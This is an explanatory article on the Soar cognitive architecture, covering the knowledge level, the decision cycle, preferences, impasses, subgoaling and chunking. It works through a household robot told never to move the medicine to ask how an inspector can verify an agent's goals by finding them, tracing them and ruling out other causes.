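# Soar-style cognitive architectures as a checkable account of an AI agent's goals and knowledge

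## What a cognitive architecture fixes and what it leaves to knowledge

Soar is a software system for building artificial agents, begun in the early 1980s by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. It is a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed set of mechanisms that store, apply and learn an agent's knowledge, whatever the agent's task. The knowledge itself (rules, facts and remembered episodes) differs from one agent to the next and can change with experience. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) counts agents on more than twenty real robots, and others in computer games and large simulations. All of them run on the same architecture, and their builders never edit the C and C++ code that implements it.

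That division suggests a way to check what an AI agent is doing and why. If the mechanisms are always the same and everything else is readable rules and facts, an inspector might be able to find the agent's goals, follow how they combine with its knowledge to produce an action, and confirm that nothing else produced it. This leaves open how far the method works in practice and whether agents built from neural networks allow anything similar.

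The owner of a household robot tells it to clear the table but never to move the medicine. The table holds a plate, a cup and a bottle of pills, and the robot starts to reach for the plate. An inspector wants to know what drives that movement, and in particular whether the instruction about the medicine plays any part. Watching the arm won't answer this, because a robot that follows the instruction and one that simply takes the nearest object first may both reach for the plate. Their behavior may differ only when the bottle is the one thing left.

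### Architecture and content

Newell's account of where behaviour comes from starts with computer hardware. A processor's design is fixed, but the same machine can keep an inventory or play a game, depending on the program in its memory. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) apply this idea to minds. The architecture is the fixed structure, and the other main contributors to behaviour are the goal, the task environment and the agent's knowledge. They define a goal as including both knowledge of the situation the agent is to bring about and a commitment to govern behaviour accordingly. On this definition, a robot that only stores the sentence about the medicine does not yet have the goal.

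Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, describe behaviour as architecture times content. The multiplication is figurative and means that neither factor produces behaviour alone; they state explicitly that an architecture without content does nothing. They also note that the line between the two depends on the level of description. A word processor is content for the computer that runs it and architecture for the documents people write in it. An architecture is therefore fixed only relative to a particular level, which an inspector has to specify. In Soar, the line runs between the underlying program and the rules and facts that an agent's builder loads into it.

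Newell and colleagues hold that a perfect architecture would not be needed to explain an agent's behavior, because the goal, the task and the knowledge would be enough to predict it. Real architectures have limits that also affect behavior. In people, these limits appear as slow responses, memory errors and slips of the tongue. In the robot, they might appear as an arm that moves before the program has determined that the cup is leaning on the pill bottle. Newell and colleagues also concede that the programs an architecture runs make its effects hard to see, which critics of unified theories have raised as an objection.

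### The knowledge level

The idea of describing an agent by its goals and knowledge alone comes from *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), a presidential address that later writers usually cite by its 1982 printing. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electronic circuits up to programs, and could work at one level while largely ignoring the others. Newell proposed one more level above the program. An agent at this level consists only of a body that can act, knowledge and goals, where a goal is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. One law, the principle of rationality, connects these parts: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

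"Selects" has a technical meaning here. An action that passes the principle joins a set of candidates, and further principles narrow the set. Write $A(G)$ for the actions that the agent knows will lead to goal $G$. Newell's principle of equipotence admits every member of $A(G)$ on equal terms. Where there are two goals, his principle of joint satisfaction keeps only the actions that serve both, $A(G_1) \cap A(G_2)$. If the robot's instructions are treated as two goals, and moving any object counts as progress towards a clear table, the sets come out as follows:

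- for clearing the table: move the plate, move the cup, move the bottle;
- for leaving the medicine in place: move the plate, move the cup, wait;
- for both together: move the plate, move the cup.

The two instructions explain why the arm does not go to the bottle, but not why it goes to the plate rather than the cup. Newell would look for a further goal, such as minimising effort, to break the tie. Once the plate and cup are gone, the first set contains only "move the bottle", the second only "wait", and the intersection is empty. Ranking the goals would help, and the word "never" suggests how the owner would rank them. But Newell argued that no extension of the principle determines the action in every case. He called the knowledge level radically incomplete, meaning that whole ranges of behaviour can be explained only at a lower level. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or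 the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal her lover to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is her rival. A reader who knew everything the princess knows and wants still could not work out which door she chose.

Newell also has an unusual definition of knowledge: whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality predicts the agent's behaviour. Knowledge in this sense has no physical form or location. The symbol level, which consists of data structures and programs, sits below the knowledge level and implements it imperfectly. The table shows Newell's mapping between the two levels and applies it to the robot, imagined as a Soar agent. An operator, in the last row, is a candidate action or reasoning step.

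| Knowledge level | Symbol level | The robot in Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The whole symbol system | The architecture with this robot's rules, facts and memories |
| Actions | Symbol systems connected to sensors and motors | Commands to the arm |
| Knowledge | Symbol structures plus the processes that use them | The fact that the bottle holds medicine, plus the rules that test it |
| Goals | Further structures and processes of the same kind | Some representation of the two instructions |
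| Principle of rationality | The total problem-solving process | The cycle that proposes, compares, selects and applies operators |

An inspector can examine only what is in the right-hand columns. A knowledge-level description can fit machines with quite different internal workings. Varma (2014) makes this point in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* by comparing Soar with ACT-R, another long-running architecture. Both implement rational behaviour, but Soar learns new procedures that speed up later problem solving, while ACT-R gathers statistics over its experience to maximise expected utility.

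One action can also fit several knowledge-level descriptions, and this reverse problem is worse for the inspector. Suppose the robot pulls the tablecloth away and the bottle goes with it. The robot may have no goal of leaving the medicine alone. It may have the goal but not know that the bottle contains medicine. Or it may have the goal and every relevant fact, but have failed to infer in the time available that a moving cloth carries along whatever stands on it. These three faults call for different repairs, so it matters which one occurred. The third can't be properly represented at the knowledge level, where an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Newell accepted this as a defect of the approximation and directed readers to the symbol level for the remedy.

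Whether goals at this level are real is a separate dispute. Newell compared his proposal with the intentional stance of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett left the choice of level to the observer, while Newell held that all computer levels, including the knowledge level, are as real as anything else. An inspector can stay neutral on this and still require any claim about the robot's goals to be backed by its symbol structures and processes.

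### What Soar fixes

All Soar agents share the same memories, process for matching rules against working memory, procedure for choosing an operator, and learning mechanisms. The rules are mostly knowledge, and they vary by agent. A rule, which older papers call a production, is an if-then unit of knowledge. It fires when its conditions match working memory, the symbol structures that describe the agent's present situation, goals and intermediate results. A rule against moving medicine is specific to this robot, just as much as the fact that its plates go in the left-hand cupboard.

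Laird explains that matching rules fire in parallel and that each contributes knowledge to a decision, so a rule is not the same thing as an action. Many rules create preferences, which are statements, for example, that an operator is acceptable or is better than another. In *SOAR*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) say that a fixed procedure interprets these preferences and that this procedure contains no knowledge about particular tasks. The robot's choice of the plate over the bottle therefore has to come from its rules and what they match.

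The talk of generic rules does have a basis, though. The 1987 version of Soar came with 52 general-purpose default rules for handling impasses, which occur when Soar's preferences or rules do not settle what to do next. If several operators tied, for instance, the default rules set up an evaluation of each one, by simulating it if no better method was available. Without these rules or some task knowledge in their place, Soar could fall into an endless series of impasses. More specific knowledge could always override the default rules. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1989) gives the number as 55, of which 33 set up this kind of lookahead. A tutorial from the Soar project also describes a supplied "set of generic Soar operators/rules" for comparing tied operators, and the phrase "generic rules" may well come from there.

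The default rules were few compared with the knowledge in a large application. R1, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, had about 3,300 rules, and the version that Laird and colleagues report covered roughly a quarter of R1's functions. Even so, it is unclear whether the default rules count as knowledge or architecture. Rosenbloom and colleagues say they could be seen as the tip of a large body of background knowledge or as part of the architecture itself, and that at least some must be innate. An inspector has to read them in either case, because they can change what the robot does.

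Laird notes that working memory has no predefined structure for goals. The person who builds the robot decides how to record "never move the medicine", and nothing in the architecture labels that record as the owner's instruction. The older papers do give goals a dedicated slot, but there "goal" mostly means the workspace that Soar creates to resolve an impasse, now called a substate. A list of every "goal" in a 1987 Soar agent would consist mostly of items such as "resolve the tie between these three operators". Such a list would help a reader follow the agent's reasoning but reveal little about what the owner asked for.

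### Three tests: location, route and exclusivity

Newell's analysis of how programmers talk comes close to a standard for inspecting an agent, though he did not offer it as one. He observed that when programmers say a program "knows" something, they mean that some structure in the program holds that knowledge and that the structure helped select the action, in the way the principle of rationality describes. When they say a program can't do something because it lacks a piece of knowledge, they presuppose that the program has no other way to arrive at that action. Applied to goals, this gives three tests: a structure in the agent holds the goal (location), that structure helps select the action (route), and the agent has no other way to arrive at the action (exclusivity). An account of an agent's goals is structural, and checkable, to the extent that it passes these tests.

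Location requires the inspector to find, before the robot acts, the structure that represents the goal. An entry in working memory that marks the bottle as not to be moved would pass, and so would a rule that creates a "prohibit" preference against any operator that moves it. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes such preferences as a way to guarantee that a condition never occurs during a search, with no need to test for it at the end. Editing the structure gives stronger evidence than reading it. If the inspector changes the entry to name the cup instead of the bottle, the robot should start to protect the cup.

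A robot can behave perfectly and still fail this test, because its behavior may result from a missing operator and not from a goal. Rosenbloom and colleagues give the example of the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a small board. If Soar's only operator slides a tile, no solution ever lifts a tile off the board, although no rule forbids it. Similarly, a robot with no operator for grasping bottles will never pick up the medicine, but an inspector will find no goal behind this restraint, which lasts only until somebody adds a grasping operator.

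Once the inspector has found the structure, they can check how it led to the action by reading Soar's trace, which records the sequence of rule firings, operator selections and substates. A good trace for the robot would show the instruction matching a rule, the rule creating a preference against moving the bottle, and the decision procedure excluding that operator and selecting the plate. If the inspector deletes the instruction and runs the same situation again, the preference should disappear. The check fails if the instruction is in working memory but no rule tests it. It also fails if the only evidence is an explanation the robot produces afterwards, unless that explanation matches the recorded steps.

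Exclusivity is the hardest to establish, because a trace records which rules fired but not which would have fired otherwise. Suppose a second rule rejects lifting anything heavy, and the bottle is heavy. The robot would then leave the medicine where it is even without the owner's instruction, and only a test with a lighter bottle would show whether the instruction has any effect. Default rules can cause the same problem less visibly. One that Rosenbloom and colleagues print rejects all the operators in a conflict when Soar has no candidate problem space, meaning no set of states and operators in which to work on the conflict. If one of the robot's rules ranked the bottle above the cup and another ranked the cup above the bottle, this default could reject both, and the robot would leave the bottle alone for a reason unrelated to medicine.

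To show that an agent passes, the inspector needs to rerun it without the goal in many situations or, better, use model checking, which automatically and exhaustively searches a formal model of the system for violations of a stated property. The search has to cover anything else that can drive the arm, such as a remote control that bypasses Soar. Few large agents are likely to pass in full, but a failure isn't always bad. Two independent reasons for leaving the medicine alone make the robot safer, but they also make it harder to tell which one explains its current behaviour.

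### Language-model agents and learned policies

Most current AI agents have no rule memory of this kind. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and a language-model agent combines one with a scaffold, an ordinary program that supplies the model with prompts, memory, tools and control flow. If such an agent ran the robot, the owner's instruction would probably be a plain English sentence in the prompt. That sentence would be easy to find, but its effect on the arm would depend on a very large number of numerical weights, which are learned in training rather than written as rules by a programmer. The scaffold's code may also add goals or block actions.

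A learned policy is a neural network trained to map observations, such as camera images, directly to actions without hand-written rules. If its designers penalised it in training whenever the bottle moved, the finished robot might leave the bottle alone in a thousand trials. Its knowledge-level description would then be the same as that of the Soar robot with its explicit prohibition. Those trials alone would not show whether the network represents anything about medicine or has only learned to avoid small orange cylinders.

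## How Soar chooses actions and creates subgoals

A Soar agent repeats one short cycle. Sensor data come in, rules fire until no more can fire, a fixed procedure picks one operator, more rules carry that operator out, and any resulting commands go to the motors. According to the *Introduction* to the Soar 9.6.5 manual, the principle behind this design is that each decision combines current sensory data with whatever relevant knowledge the agent retrieves at run time, and that Soar never compiles decisions into uninterruptible sequences. An inspector of the household robot should therefore not expect to find a stored list of movements, and has to look for the reason the arm went to the plate in the cycle in which the robot chose the plate.

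### From input to output

The Soar manual divides the cycle into five phases: input, proposal, decision, application and output. Most rule firing happens in the proposal phase, which Laird calls elaboration. Some rules draw inferences about the situation, others propose operators, and others compare the proposed operators. A rule fires once for each match, so a proposal rule can produce one operator for every object on the table.

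All matching rules fire in parallel, but firing happens in waves because what one rule adds can make another match. Lehman and colleagues show this with a model of a baseball pitcher. In the first wave, a rule adds the batter's handedness to working memory. That triggers two rules in the second wave, one proposing a curve ball and the other a fast ball. In the third wave, the two proposals trigger a rule that adds a preference for the curve ball. When no more rules fire or retract, the phase has reached quiescence and the decision procedure runs.

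Waiting for quiescence matters for an instruction such as "never move the medicine" because the rule that enforces it may fire only in a late wave. The 1987 version of Soar did not always wait. Laird and colleagues report that the rules usually settled in fewer than ten waves, but if they had not settled after a preset number, Soar made its decision using the preferences accumulated so far. A prohibition due in a later wave would not have affected that decision.

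Rules that carry out an operator stay inactive until the decision procedure selects that operator, even if new input satisfies their other conditions. During the application phase, Soar keeps re-evaluating the preferences. If they come to favour another operator, Soar drops the current one immediately but doesn't choose a replacement until the next decision phase, when all the relevant rules have had a chance to fire.

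### Temporary and lasting changes

Whether a change to working memory lasts depends on the kind of rule that made it. Inferences, proposals and comparisons last only while their conditions hold. If a rule proposes driving forward because the path is clear, the proposal disappears when an obstacle comes into range. Changes made by application rules stay until another rule deletes them or the state they belong to disappears. They have to persist because carrying out an operator often makes its own conditions false. For example, a block must be clear before another block can be put on it, and it is no longer clear afterwards.

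The manual calls the temporary kind of backing i-support (for "instantiation support") and the lasting kind o-support (for "operator support"). Soar determines which applies from the rule's structure. Roughly, a rule makes lasting changes if its conditions test the currently selected operator and its actions don't propose a new one.

This affects where the robot's instruction can be stored. Suppose the speech system places the owner's words in working memory for a second or two. If an ordinary inference rule copies them, the copy vanishes when they do, before the robot reaches for the table. To keep the instruction, the builder needs an operator that records it, and the manual recommends storing such memories in the topstate, the state that exists from the start of the run. Conversely, if an application rule records that the bottle holds pills, the record stays in memory after the owner has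 emptied the bottle, even though it is no longer true.

### Which preferences count first

There are eleven types of preference, and the decision procedure considers them in eight steps.

| Step | Preference | What the procedure does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require | Selects a single required operator at once, unless it also has a prohibit preference. That clash causes an impasse, as do two required operators |
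| 2 | Acceptable | Collects every operator with this preference as a candidate |
| 3 | Prohibit | Drops candidates with this preference |
| 4 | Reject | Drops candidates with this preference. A sole survivor wins, and an empty set causes an impasse |
| 5 | Better, worse | Drops any candidate that is worse than another candidate |
| 6 | Best | Drops all the others if at least one candidate is best |
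| 7 | Worst | Drops the worst candidates, unless every candidate is worst |
| 8 | Indifferent (three types, one of them numeric) | Picks among the survivors if they are all mutually indifferent. Otherwise causes an impasse |

The process can also end early after step 5, 6 or 7 if only one candidate is left. An operator marked as better than a "best" operator beats it, because step 5 comes before step 6. The manual acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive but gives the reason that knowledge comparing two operators should outweigh knowledge about only one.

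Prohibit and reject preferences have the same effect unless another rule requires the same operator. Soar checks require preferences at step 1, before it considers rejections, so a require preference overrides a rejection but not a prohibition. Suppose the robot has a rule that requires it to move anything standing in a puddle. If the builder had used "reject" for the medicine, the robot would pick up the bottle when a drink spilled around it. Because the builder used "prohibit", the conflict between the two preferences stops the decision.

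Numeric preferences encode expected reward, which the agent can adjust through experience. Soar uses them only at step 8, to choose among operators that nothing else has separated. Laird points out that the agent therefore doesn't have to rely on learned numbers to avoid a danger when it has other knowledge about it. Without numeric preferences, Soar by default picks at random among indifferent operators. An explanation of the robot's choice may therefore end with a random draw, and the inspector should report that rather than look for a further motive.

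Soar's preferences have also changed between versions. In 1987 there were seven values, which did not include require or prohibit. Both "better" and "indifferent" were transitive, so if A was better than B and B was better than C, then A was better than C. The current manual rules out such implied preferences.

### The table-clearing robot in six rules

The following rules are a simplified version of the household robot. The plate is nearest to its hand, then the bottle, then the cup.

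```
Working memory at the start
  task         clear the table
  never-move   medicine
  plate        kind: plate     30 cm away
  bottle       kind: bottle    40 cm away    label: pills
  cup          kind: cup       50 cm away

R1  IF an object's label reads "pills"
    THEN add the kind "medicine" to that object

R2  IF the task is to clear the table and an object is still out
    THEN propose moving that object

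R3  IF a proposed operator would move an object
       whose kind appears under never-move
    THEN prohibit that operator

R4  IF one proposed operator moves a nearer object than another
    THEN the first is better than the second

R5  IF the topstate's current operator is to move an object
    THEN write a command to move it on the output link

R6  IF the robot is running
    THEN propose waiting, and mark waiting as worst
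```

The output link is the part of working memory from which the arm's controller reads its commands. R5 is the only rule here whose effects last, so a working robot would need another rule to delete the command when the arm has finished. In Soar's own notation, R3 might look like this:

```
sp {table*evaluate*prohibit-forbidden-kind
   (state <s> ^never-move <kind>
              ^operator <o> +)
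   (<o> ^name move-object
        ^object <x>)
   (<x> ^kind <kind>)
-->
   (<s> ^operator <o> ~)}
```

Words in angle brackets are variables. The plus sign matches an operator that a rule has proposed, and the tilde creates a prohibit preference. Because `<kind>` appears twice, the rule fires only if the object's kind and the forbidden kind are the same.

In the first cycle, R1 and R2 fire in the first wave. R6 fires alongside them. R3 and R4 need proposals to test, so they follow in the second wave. The decision procedure then has these preferences:

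| Operator | Preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move plate | Acceptable (R2), better than moving the bottle or the cup (R4) | Sole survivor after step 7, so selected |
| Move bottle | Acceptable (R2), better than moving the cup (R4), prohibit (R3) | Out at step 3 |
| Move cup | Acceptable (R2) | Out at step 5, being worse than moving the plate |
| Wait | Acceptable and worst (R6) | Out at step 7 |

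Once the plate is gone, the bottle is nearer than the cup, but the prohibition removes the bottle at step 3, so the robot takes the cup. If Soar compared the two first, the bottle would eliminate the cup, the prohibition would then eliminate the bottle, and the robot would wait even though it was allowed to move the cup. Once the cup is gone too, only the bottle is left, so waiting is the only candidate after step 4 and wins.

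If the builder had written R3 with "worst" instead of "prohibit", the first movement would be the same, so testing only that movement would not reveal the difference. At the second choice, Soar would eliminate the cup at step 5 because the bottle is nearer. Bottle and wait would then both be "worst", so step 7 would remove neither, and Soar would reach an impasse over whether to touch the medicine.

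An inspector can now edit the robot's goal and its knowledge separately, by changing one entry at a time.

| Edit | R1 and R3 in the trace | Order of actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | R1 marks the bottle as medicine, R3 prohibits moving the bottle | Plate, cup, wait |
| Never-move names cups instead of medicine | R1 marks the bottle as medicine, R3 prohibits moving the cup | Plate, bottle, wait |
| The label reads "salt" instead of "pills" | Neither rule fires | Plate, bottle, cup, wait |
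| The never-move entry is missing | R1 marks the bottle as medicine, R3 does not fire | Plate, bottle, cup, wait |

The robot takes the plate first in every run, so the instruction about the medicine does not affect that choice. R3 fires and the prohibition appears in the trace, but the robot would have reached for the plate anyway because it is nearest. The instruction first makes a difference at the second choice.

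The last two runs produce identical movements for different reasons. In one, the robot still has the instruction but doesn't know that the bottle contains medicine. In the other, it knows about the medicine but has no instruction. A reader can tell the runs apart by checking the trace to see whether R1 fires.

### When the preferences don't settle the matter

The rules above always give Soar a single operator to select. Small changes to them produce each of the four types of impasse:

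- **Tie:** without R4, nothing ranks the plate against the cup.
- **Conflict:** a new rule that puts fragile objects first ranks the cup above the plate, while R4 ranks the plate above the cup.
- **Constraint failure:** the puddle rule requires moving the bottle and R3 prohibits it.
- **No-change:** without R6, a table holding only the bottle leaves no candidates at all (a state no-change). Without R5, Soar selects "move plate" but no rule carries it out (an operator no-change).

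Most impasses are a normal part of running the agent. Laird notes that an operator no-change also occurs when an action takes several cycles in the outside world, as carrying a plate does, and the usual response is to wait. Constraint failures are harder to resolve because, according to the Soar manual, no additional preference can settle them. One of the clashing preferences has to retract. An example in the manual's chapter on syntax handles a top-level constraint failure by printing a message and halting the agent. For the robot, halting would protect the medicine but also stop the tidying for the evening.

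Lists of impasse types vary. Laird gives three, combining ties with conflicts and leaving out constraint failures. The 1987 list also has four types, but the fourth is "rejection", which occurs when rules reject the current choice and no alternative exists. Someone comparing traces from different decades needs to check which list applies.

For every impasse, Soar creates a substate. Laird and colleagues gave the general principle two names in 1987. Universal subgoaling means that Soar can set up a subgoal for any decision that its immediate knowledge doesn't settle. Automatic subgoaling means that Soar creates subgoals only in response to impasses, so no rule creates one directly. The architecture also writes the reason for the substate into working memory. For the tie between plate and cup, the record would contain roughly this:

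```
S2   type: state         impasse: tie          attribute: operator
     choices: multiple   superstate: S1
     items: move-plate, move-cup               item-count: 2
```

Rules can read these entries but can't create, change or remove them. An inspector who wants to know why the robot is deliberating can therefore trust them more than a note written by the robot's own rules.

Inside the substate, Soar runs the same cycle with a separate set of preferences, and rules there can use any kind of knowledge. In the baseball model, the pitcher resolves a tie by recalling a windy game in which a fast ball to a left-handed batter led to a home run. This memory leads to a preference for the curve, which counts as a result because it is attached to the state above. When the impasse ends, Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except the results.

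To support a result after its substate is gone, Soar builds a temporary rule, called a justification, whose conditions are the facts in the higher states that led to the result. If those facts change, Soar retracts a preference that depended on them. Chunking creates a permanent and more general version of the same rule. If the reasoning depended on the absence of something within the substate, the justification omits that condition and can be too general.

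A substate can also end without an answer. If somebody removes the cup while the robot is comparing it with the plate, only one object is left to move and the tie disappears. Facts can also change while Soar is still reasoning from them. The manual's example is an exploration robot that decides on a distant destination partly because it has enough power. If its power then failed, an older version of Soar could continue the journey anyway. Soar now keeps a list, called the Goal Dependency Set, of the higher-level facts behind each lasting element in a substate. When one of these facts changes, Soar discards the substate and starts again. Despite its name, the list contains facts, not goals. It does not cover lasting records in the topstate, so the outdated note about the pills would remain.

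### Breaking a tie by look-ahead

Suppose the builder has deleted R4 and the cup is leaning on the pill bottle. Plate and cup tie, and R3 does not object to the cup, because the cup isn't medicine. Soar's *Planning and Learning*, a tutorial, explains how a supplied set of rules resolves ties of this kind by trying out operators on a copy of the situation:

1. In the substate S2, a rule proposes an operator called evaluate-operator for the plate and another for the cup. Soar picks one of them at random, say the cup's.
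2. No rule can work out the evaluation directly, so Soar reaches a second impasse and creates S3.
3. Rules copy the contents of the topstate into S3, copy the operator "move cup", and reject all other operators there.
4. A simulation rule removes the cup from the copied table and tips the bottle over.
5. A rule that checks the imagined result finds that medicine has moved and marks the outcome as a failure.
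6. The supplied rules turn "failure" into a reject preference against moving the real cup.

Only the plate and waiting are left, and waiting is marked worst, so Soar selects the plate without evaluating it and removes both substates. The builder has to write the rules for steps 4 and 5 because the supplied rules don't cover leaning cups or medicine. If the builder's rules are wrong or missing, the look-ahead will approve the cup. The protection is also weaker than R3's because it ends in a rejection, which a require preference would override.

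The tutorial warns that a shallow copy shares its objects with the original, so an imagined change also alters the real record. If the robot used a shallow copy of the table to imagine the cup in the cupboard, it would mark the actual cup as put away and leave it on the table. An inspector could find this error in the trace, but only by checking which object the simulation rule had changed.

Deliberation also takes time. Rules in a substate can monitor the time and trigger a poor or even random choice if it runs short, so a robot with the right goal and all the relevant facts can still knock over the bottle. An agent that isn't learning doesn't store the result of its deliberation, so it has to repeat the whole search the next time the same tie arises.

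### Breaking down an abstract operator

R5 passes "move plate" to the arm as a single command, but real arms usually need smaller steps. Laird describes a move-block operator that breaks down into pick-up and put-down, which break down further into movements such as lowering the arm and closing the gripper. *Subgoals*, a Soar tutorial on programming a tank, teaches the same technique of breaking down complex problems while the agent runs.

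In the robot, the builder would replace R5 with rules that respond to the impasse. Soar selects "move plate", finds no rule that carries it out, and creates a substate. A rule there proposes "pick up plate". If no rule carries out that operator either, Soar creates another substate, where rules propose opening the gripper, lowering the arm and so on. Laird stresses that Soar has no fixed structure that specifies the breakdown and no fixed sequence of steps. The steps depend on the knowledge available at the time, so the inspector can't tell in advance what they will be. But the stack of substates shows what each small movement is for. For example, the gripper closes as part of picking up the plate, which is part of moving the plate.

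The breakdown can also bypass R3. Suppose the bottle is in the arm's way and a rule in the substate proposes pushing it aside. As written, R3 doesn't match, because it tests for the never-move entry and the proposed operator on the same state, and here the entry is on the topstate while the proposal is in the substate. Each substate has its own preferences, so the prohibition in the topstate doesn't carry over. The builder must copy the entry into the substate or write a version of R3 that follows the link to the state above. Even then, the rule can match only if the operator's description identifies the bottle as the thing that will move.

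All external action goes through the topstate. Substates have no direct connection to the sensors or motors, and Laird explains that this allows reasoning in the topstate to monitor every interaction with the outside world. But the builder has to write the rules that do this monitoring. A rule in a substate can write a motor command on the topstate's output link, and if no other rule checks the command, Soar sends it to the motors.

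The output link therefore gives an inspector one list of commands to read, but that list may be incomplete. Soar also lets a builder register outside functions that a rule can call directly with an action named `exec`. If one of those functions moves the arm, the movement may not appear on the output link, so an inspector should search the rules for `exec` calls before relying on the list.

### No fixed place for a goal

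Soar records the reason for every substate in a standard form, but it has no standard form for the task, so the builder has to choose one. According to the manual, the builder can either put a description of the desired situation in working memory, with general rules that compare it with the present one, or leave the goal implicit in rules that test for particular features. The manual's example program, which stacks three blocks into a tower, takes the implicit approach. A single rule detects the finished tower and halts the agent, and working memory contains no description of the goal.

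The household robot's builder has the same choice. R2 tests an entry named "task", so the inspector can find the goal of clearing the table and edit it. If the builder dropped that condition, R2 would propose moving any object that was still out. The robot would clear this table in the same order, but the goal would exist only in how the builder wrote the rule.

An entry's name doesn't show what the entry does either. Apart from a few entries that the architecture creates itself, a name matters only if a rule tests for it. If R3 tests for the name "note-7", the entry with that name governs the robot, while an entry called "goal" that no rule tests has no effect. The entry called "desired" holds the desired situation only by a convention of the look-ahead rules.

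Even the definitions of the preferences can mislead. The manual says that an operator with a "prohibit" preference cannot be selected if the goal is to be achieved, but none of the eight steps looks up a goal. If R3 prohibited moving the bottle, the decision procedure would treat the preference the same way whatever the reason for it, even if there were none.

Early Soar had a slot for goals, which the architecture filled. Rules could create preferences about the problem space, the state and the operator, but not about the goal. The builder still supplied the content of the task. For the sliding-tile puzzle, Laird and colleagues assumed that the first goal started with a name and a description of the desired board attached.

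A task goal in Soar is therefore whatever the rules treat as one. To identify it, the inspector has to find an entry or a rule condition and then show what depends on it, so completing the location test requires some of the work of the route test.

### The three tests on an agent that is not learning

Switching off chunking and reward learning keeps the rules and their numeric preferences fixed, but the agent's other knowledge can still change. Laird notes that an agent can deliberately store facts in its long-term memory at any time, and that Soar's episodic memory, when in use, records a new episode after every decision. Searches are also more likely to retrieve recent episodes. Two runs with the same rules may therefore differ because of what the agent has stored, so the inspector needs to restore those memories as well as working memory before repeating a run. The six-rule robot uses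 neither memory, so its runs are easier to repeat.

The robot's instruction about the medicine passes the location test. The never-move entry is in working memory before the robot acts, R3 tests it, and changing it to name cups makes the robot protect the cup. By contrast, the inspector will find only R4's comparison of distances behind the robot's habit of taking nearer objects first. No entry represents effort, even though an observer might say that the robot wants to save effort.

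The route is short enough to follow completely. R1 marks the bottle as medicine, R3 matches the mark against the never-move entry and creates a prohibition, and the decision procedure drops the operator at step 3. The prohibition's effect is easier to check because rules can't test any preferences except the acceptable ones, which identify the available operators. No other rule can react to the prohibition, so it can affect the robot only through the decision procedure.

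To check exclusivity, the inspector can work backwards from the arm. Only R5 writes motor commands, it does so only when the current operator is a move, and only R2 proposes moves. While R1 recognises the bottle as medicine and the never-move entry remains, R3 prohibits any proposal to move the bottle, so no command to move it can reach the arm unless something bypasses the output link. The inspector also has to check whether anything else would have kept the robot away from the bottle. Deleting the never-move entry makes the robot take the bottle second, so no other rule was protecting it in this situation. With thousands of rules, the inspector would need model checking instead.

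Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave the medicine where it is. If somebody turns the bottle so the camera can't see the label, Soar retracts R1's inference and the prohibition that depends on it, and the robot picks up the pills after the plate. The instruction is still in working memory, unchanged. The inspector would find the fault in R1, whose inference about what is in a bottle lasts only while the robot can read the label.

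## How learning changes a Soar agent's rules

The six-rule robot was easy to inspect partly because nothing it did could change its rules. Soar has two mechanisms that can change an agent's rules: chunking compiles the reasoning in a substate into a new rule, and reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers in rules that create numeric preferences. If either is running, the agent's rules may be different a few days after an inspector reads them.

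Laird describes chunking as automatic, and once it is on, Soar normally learns whenever a substate returns a result. But chunking is off by default, according to the Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*. The builder can also restrict it to particular states, so the inspector needs to know the settings as well as the rules.

### Compiling a substate

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, presented chunking as a general mechanism that acquires rules from goal-based experience. The algorithm starts when a rule in a substate creates something attached to a higher state, which makes it a result:

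1. Soar makes the result the action of a new rule.
2. It looks at each working-memory element that the result-producing rule tested. If the element belongs to a higher state, Soar keeps it as a condition.
3. If the element exists only in the substate, Soar finds the rule that created it and examines that rule's conditions in the same way. This is called back-tracing.
4. When no local elements are left to trace, Soar replaces particular objects with variables, keeps the constants that the reasoning required, and adds any comparisons, such as "less than", that the rules imposed.
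5. Soar stores the new rule, called a chunk, without waiting for the impasse to end.

Take the table with the cup leaning on the pill bottle. R4 is missing again, so moving the plate and moving the cup tie. This time the builder has written rules that work out the danger directly, without simulating anything:

```
T1  IF one of the tied operators would move an object
       and that object is leaning on a second object
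    THEN note in the substate that the operator
         would topple the second object

T2  IF a note in the substate links an operator
       to an object it would topple
       and that object's kind appears under never-move
       in the state above
    THEN reject the operator in the state above

T3  IF one of the tied operators would move a plate
    THEN note in the substate that it needs both hands
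```

T1 and T2 fire in turn, and T2 creates a reject preference against moving the cup. Back-tracing from that preference gives the following:

| What the rules tested | Tested by | What Soar does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Note that moving the cup would topple the bottle | T2 | Local, so traces it to T1 |
| "Medicine" under never-move | T2 | Keeps it as a condition |
| The bottle's kind, "medicine" | T2 | Keeps it as a condition |
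| "Move cup" listed among the tied operators | T1 | Traces it to the proposal in the topstate and keeps that |
| The cup as the object to be moved | T1 | Keeps it as a condition |
| The cup leaning on the bottle | T1 | Keeps it as a condition |

T3 also fired, but nothing that led to the rejection depended on its note, so back-tracing never reaches it. In a simplified form, the new rule is:

```
sp {chunk*reject*move-object*would-topple
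   (state <s1> ^operator <o1> +
               ^never-move <k1>)
   (<o1> ^name move-object
         ^object <x1>)
   (<x1> ^leans-on <y1>)
   (<y1> ^kind <k1>)
-->
   (<s1> ^operator <o1> -)}
```

The minus sign at the end creates the reject preference. The rule doesn't contain the cup or the bottle, so it will also stop the robot from moving a book that leans on a box of tablets. It doesn't contain the word "medicine" either. T2 uses one variable for both the object's kind and the forbidden kind, and the new rule does too, so its effect will change if the owner's instruction does. If T2 had tested for the word "medicine" and ignored the never-move entry, the learned rule would contain that word too.

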